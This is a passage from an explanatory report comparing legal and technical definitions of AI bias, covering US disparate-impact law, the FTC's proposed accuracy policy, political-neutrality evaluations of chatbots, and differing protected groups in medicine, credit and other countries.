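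The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. A power company required its workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the work, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups.

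Defenders of this view add that people can't protect themselves from a biased tool, because applicants for jobs and housing seldom choose the technology that screens them. The civil-liberties group EPIC makes this argument in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) and concludes that algorithmic discrimination is an unfair business practice even where no specific AI law forbids it. Its main precedent is a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition without testing the accuracy of its matches, and the FTC found that this especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

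Some of the evidence for judging tools by their effects is weaker than it appears, because it also fits a definition of bias as unequal treatment. A letter from 21 attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), cites a tutoring company that paid $365,000 to settle a case over software that rejected applicants above a certain age. Rejecting people for their age is disparate treatment, which counts as bias under every definition. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability. A civil-rights coalition published the poll, and people who define discrimination as unequal treatment could also have agreed.

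US law has never banned gaps between groups in hiring as such. It lets an employer keep a requirement that affects one group more than another if the job justifies it, so the practical dispute is over how strong the justification must be. The most serious objection to treating every gap as bias is that employers could hardly select anyone, because almost any job requirement affects some group more than another. A test of lifting strength excludes more women than men, and a demand for ten years' experience excludes young people.

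### Unequal treatment

The Trump administration judges a tool by how it reaches its decisions. If race and sex play no part in them, the administration does not count different results between groups as discrimination. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, set out to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department stopped applying disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

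The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes the fullest argument for this view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued on 9 June 2026. The opinion argues that the Constitution guarantees people equal laws rather than equal results. It reasons that an employer that can be sued over a racial gap in results will try to remove it, and that the easiest way is to take race into account. Because the government may not discriminate by race itself, the opinion concludes, it may not push private firms to do so either.

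Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, decided in 2009. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact case, so the successful candidates did not get their promotions. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a case, so discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

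*Ricci* also supports the other side, because it shows that existing law already punishes employers who overcorrect. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city gave in to the pressure even though it probably faced no real liability. That is a fair point about one city, but the pressure is often weak. Some of the US lenders that Black and colleagues studied rejected a fairer model because it was very slightly less accurate.

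The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci*. It argues that even a change that never mentions race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. One of the two court opinions it cites for this is a dissent. Under this argument, whether a change to the screening tool is lawful depends on the developer's motive. Suppose the employer has only 65 interviews to give. The original tool would give 40 to group A and 25 to group B, while an even split would move seven or eight of them from able people in group A to equally able people in group B. Dropping the college from the tool because it did not help predict job performance would be lawful, but dropping it to raise group B's share would make the people in group A who lost interviews victims of discrimination, even though the software and its results would be identical.

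A firm that measured its impact ratio before changing the model would then have created evidence of an unlawful motive. This would give employers another reason not to test.

The opinion also proposes a weaker version of the three-step test for disparate impact:

- The employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores (from a US college entrance exam) would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.
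- The person complaining would have to show, from the first court filing, that the specific practice caused the gap.
- An alternative would count only if it were equally effective.

An employer could probably defend the original screening tool under the first change, since preferring colleges whose graduates its managers liked is not irrational. The second change would keep many cases about software from starting, because applicants rarely have the data to prove causation until a court orders the company to hand it over. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday might not have survived it. If courts took "equally" literally, the third change would rule out a model that is 79.8% accurate when the existing one is 80% accurate.

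Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and Crowell & Moring warns that employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991, which require employers to prove business necessity. A presumption that most tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

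### The four-fifths rule and the credit rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection method with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. The June opinion declares this unlawful, and JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the opinion calls the validation process "incomprehensible".

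The guidelines have so far remained in place despite the opinion. By October 2026 the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's own personnel office, OPM, removed them from its hiring rules in July but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. That change is likely to have little immediate effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. New York City's audits would continue even if the EEOC withdrew the guidelines, because the city's own rules require impact ratios.

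The EEOC has already withdrawn other guidelines, from 1979, on affirmative action (measures that favour groups excluded in the past). Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An employer that adjusts a hiring tool to help one group has therefore lost some protection if someone from another group sues.

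The change has gone further in lending, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not recognised disparate impact since July 2026. Lenders still may not reject borrowers because of their race or use a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for it. But if a model marks down applicants from colleges whose former students often default, the federal credit rule no longer prohibits the resulting racial gap. State law may still prohibit it, and Massachusetts reached its settlement with the student lender Earnest over this kind of input. Mortgages are also different, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

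### The end of employers' demographic reports

On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The requirement had applied to tens of thousands of companies for 60 years.

In July, the EEOC proposed ending its workforce demographic reporting rule. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports could push companies to discriminate in order to diversify their staff, according to *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (Savage and Olson, 2026). The agency also said it did not need the data to enforce the law and that any small benefit did not justify the cost. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that the data had long helped the agency find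 systemic discrimination and decide where to send its investigators, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026). Kotagal has separately named AI hiring tools as a growing source of bias.

The reports counted people who had jobs, not people whom software had rejected, so they would not have revealed a biased tool directly. A firm may have few Black employees because few Black people applied, because a tool screened them out or because many left. But investigators could use the reports to compare firms. If one warehouse company's workforce is 5% Black and similar firms nearby average 20%, an investigator has a reason to ask how that company hires. The agency will now depend more on complaints.

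Employers could also use the data to clear themselves. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* found it ironic to abandon data that help both sides in a lawsuit. Some employers will keep collecting the data because state laws require it.

### Departure from accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The statement treats a system as distorted when its maker secretly steers it away from the best answer. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) set out the reasoning:

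1. AI companies lead people to believe that their systems aim for the best output the technology allows.
2. People rely on that belief and seldom check the output.
3. A company that steers its system towards some other goal without saying so may therefore be deceiving them, which the FTC Act forbids.
4. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

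A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it does, though a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Unintentional errors, such as a chatbot giving a false fact because of the limits of the technology, do not count as steering. The FTC's main example of a suspect law is Colorado's AI Act, including the version that replaced the repealed 2024 Act. The FTC fears that developers will alter outputs to avoid liability for discrimination by their customers.

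The screening tool shows where this argument fails. If accuracy means agreement with the records of the managers' decisions, the original tool is perfect and the correction adds 15 errors in 200 cases. But those decisions were wrong about 25 able people in group B and 10 in group A. If accuracy means correctly identifying who could do the job, the correction raises it from 82.5% to 90%. The FTC's own test depends on what the user wants, and an employer wants people who can do the job. A vendor who sold the original tool as the best way to find them would be closer to deceiving its customers than one who sold the corrected version.

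Accuracy and equal results can also conflict. When base rates differ between groups, a tool built to recommend equal numbers from each group may have to pass over qualified people. An employer who asked for the best candidates and did not know the vendor had built in this target would have good reason to feel misled.

Several critics of the FTC overlook this second case. The state attorneys general write that changes made to comply with discrimination law do not reduce accuracy, and the law firm ZwillGen says that reducing bias makes a model more accurate. Reducing bias often does improve accuracy when the training data are the problem. ZwillGen's example is facial recognition, which worked badly for women and people with darker skin until developers trained it on more varied faces. But the firm overstates the improvement when it says that such systems now work equally well for everyone.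 The software behind British police searches, for example, wrongly matched Black women far more often than white people at a low threshold.

Other critics say a model has no neutral state for a developer to depart from. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that every system reflects subjective choices at every stage, from the training data onwards. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one also named Albert Einstein, while the other two named Henry Ford. It is unclear which list a company would have to produce to avoid "steering". This objection is strong for questions of opinion but weaker in hiring or lending, where an employer or lender can eventually check a prediction against what happened.

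EPIC also argues that reasonable customers expect a product to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a vendor that complies does not deceive them. The FTC would presumably answer that few customers know how compliance changes the output. A short notice explaining the correction would satisfy both.

That answer weakens the FTC's case against state laws. Federal law overrides a state law most clearly when nobody could obey both, and a company can obey both by disclosing its changes. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, and Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, both make this point. The FTC could still argue that state laws interfere with its work because they push developers to make changes too complicated to explain to users. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, notes that courts have narrowed this kind of argument.

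Moriarty also thinks the theory could hurt the companies it was meant to relieve. If a product carries an implied promise to be accurate, it may also carry implied promises to keep data secure or to recommend products without favouring advertisers. A future FTC could add a promise not to discriminate.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. The statement would not have the force of law even if the FTC adopted it, though it would show which cases the agency means to bring.

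### Political slant

The federal government also uses "bias" to mean a political slant in what a chatbot writes. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, bars agencies from buying language models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted by Arnold & Porter. Its first principle is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Its second is that a model should be politically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents about how each model works.

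Neither text sets a score that a model must reach. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right, so critics doubt that agencies will apply it neutrally.

Developers have built their own tests. OpenAI published one in October 2025 with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It wrote each question in several versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative, and had another model grade the answers for five faults:

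- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political anger;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user wanted more;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to neutral on neutral questions but showed more bias on emotional ones, especially strongly liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias. That figure is low partly because most questions are not about politics. If 1% of answers were to political questions, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

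Anthropic's November 2025 test resembles the paired tests of hiring models. It sends a model two requests that differ only in political side, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' health policy and for the Republicans'. A grading model assesses whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well argued. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

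| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. All these models are now more than a year old, so the test's design matters more than the ranking.

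Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the grading, so the results could reflect favouritism. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, the two models agreed on 92% of the answers, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but the models could still share a slant, since developers train them on much of the same text. Both companies also concentrated on US politics, where two parties define the sides, and questions about Catalan independence or Indian farm subsidies do not divide people in the same way.

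Even-handedness can also conflict with truth. Suppose the evidence clearly shows that an election was fair, but one user asks for an essay arguing that it was stolen and another asks for an essay arguing that it was fair. A model that writes two equally persuasive essays does well on Anthropic's main measure. Adding a correction to the stolen-election essay would lower the model's score but make its response more truthful, which the executive order also demands. An agency would have to decide which principle comes first.

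A chatbot's political neutrality also does not show whether it discriminates. It could give both parties' arguments equal care and still rank CVs from one ethnic group lower. It could also favour one party while ranking CVs fairly.

### Medicine, hiring, credit and conversation

In medicine, applying the same standard to men and women can be a mistake. The World Health Organization's usual threshold for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A program that used 130 for everyone would label a healthy woman with a level of 125 as anaemic. Yet a paired test that changed only the patient's sex would pass that program and flag as biased one that used the correct threshold for each sex.

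But some medical adjustments for a group are unsound. For years, US laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%. A blood test that gave a white patient a score of 19 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex a score of 22. US patients start to earn waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the Black patient had to become sicker to qualify. In 2021, specialists recommended a formula without race. Its errors still differ by group, since it tends to slightly underestimate kidney function for Black patients and slightly overestimate it for others, so the choice of formula depended partly on which error did more harm.

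Unequal data cause a different problem. The attorneys general cite a *New York Times* report that genetic scores for predicting disease work best for white patients because most of the people in the training data were white. More data from other groups would improve both accuracy and equality, so there is no need to choose between them.

US hiring law allows much less adjustment by group than medicine does. A doctor may read a blood test differently for men and women. Title VII bars employers from adjusting test scores by sex, so an employer whose test underrates women has to find a better test.

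US credit law makes an unusual exception for age. A lender's scoring system may consider an applicant's age if sound statistics support it, but it may not count being 62 or older against anyone. It can score a 70-year-old higher than a 30-year-old because of age, but not lower. An auditor who expected equal treatment by age would report this lawful difference as a violation. Lenders can also use repayment records to test whether a factor predicts risk, while an employer's best evidence is often a manager's opinion.

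Open-ended conversation usually has no selection rate, qualified group or later outcome to check, so an auditor can only compare answers. ZwillGen argues that a model is malfunctioning if it advises women differently from men on the same question, or gives worse answers to people who write in nonstandard English. The second claim is easy to accept, but whether the first holds depends on the question. Someone who asks how to negotiate a salary should get the same advice under any name, but someone who asks about the signs of a heart attack may need to know that women more often have symptoms besides chest pain.

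What counts as bias in a generated picture also depends on the request. If a user asks for a portrait of the men who signed the US Declaration of Independence, a racially varied group is historically inaccurate. A request for "a doctor" has no single correct answer, but a model that always draws a white man repeats a stereotype. Neither a rule that always requires variety nor a rule that forbids any adjustment works for both requests.

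### Countries that protect different groups

A tool can also be lawful in one country and discriminatory in another because their laws protect different people. US federal law on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 or over, and only against employers who favour someone younger. EU law protects workers of every age. If a screening tool rejected everyone under 25 without good reason, a young applicant in Germany could complain of age discrimination, but one in Texas would have no such claim under federal law.

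India's constitution forbids discrimination based on caste and place of birth, among other grounds. Indian surnames often indicate caste, so a language model that reads a CV could respond to the applicant's caste. The large experiments on hiring models used names that signal US racial groups, and a model could pass all of them and still treat Dalit applicants, who belong to the lowest-ranked castes, worse than others. China's test questions for generative AI cover prejudice about people's home regions, which most Western tests omit.

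France forbids employers to discriminate by place of residence, partly because applicants from poor suburbs had trouble getting interviews. If a hiring tool rejects people from certain postcodes, French law can treat this as direct discrimination, whatever the ethnic mix of the area. US law treats postcode as a neutral factor, so an applicant would have to show that the rule harms a racial group, under a legal theory that the federal government is trying to abandon. French law also tightly restricts the collection of data on race and ethnicity. An auditor in Paris could therefore show quite easily that a tool gives lower scores to applicants from a particular suburb, but would struggle to find out which ethnic groups it harmed most.
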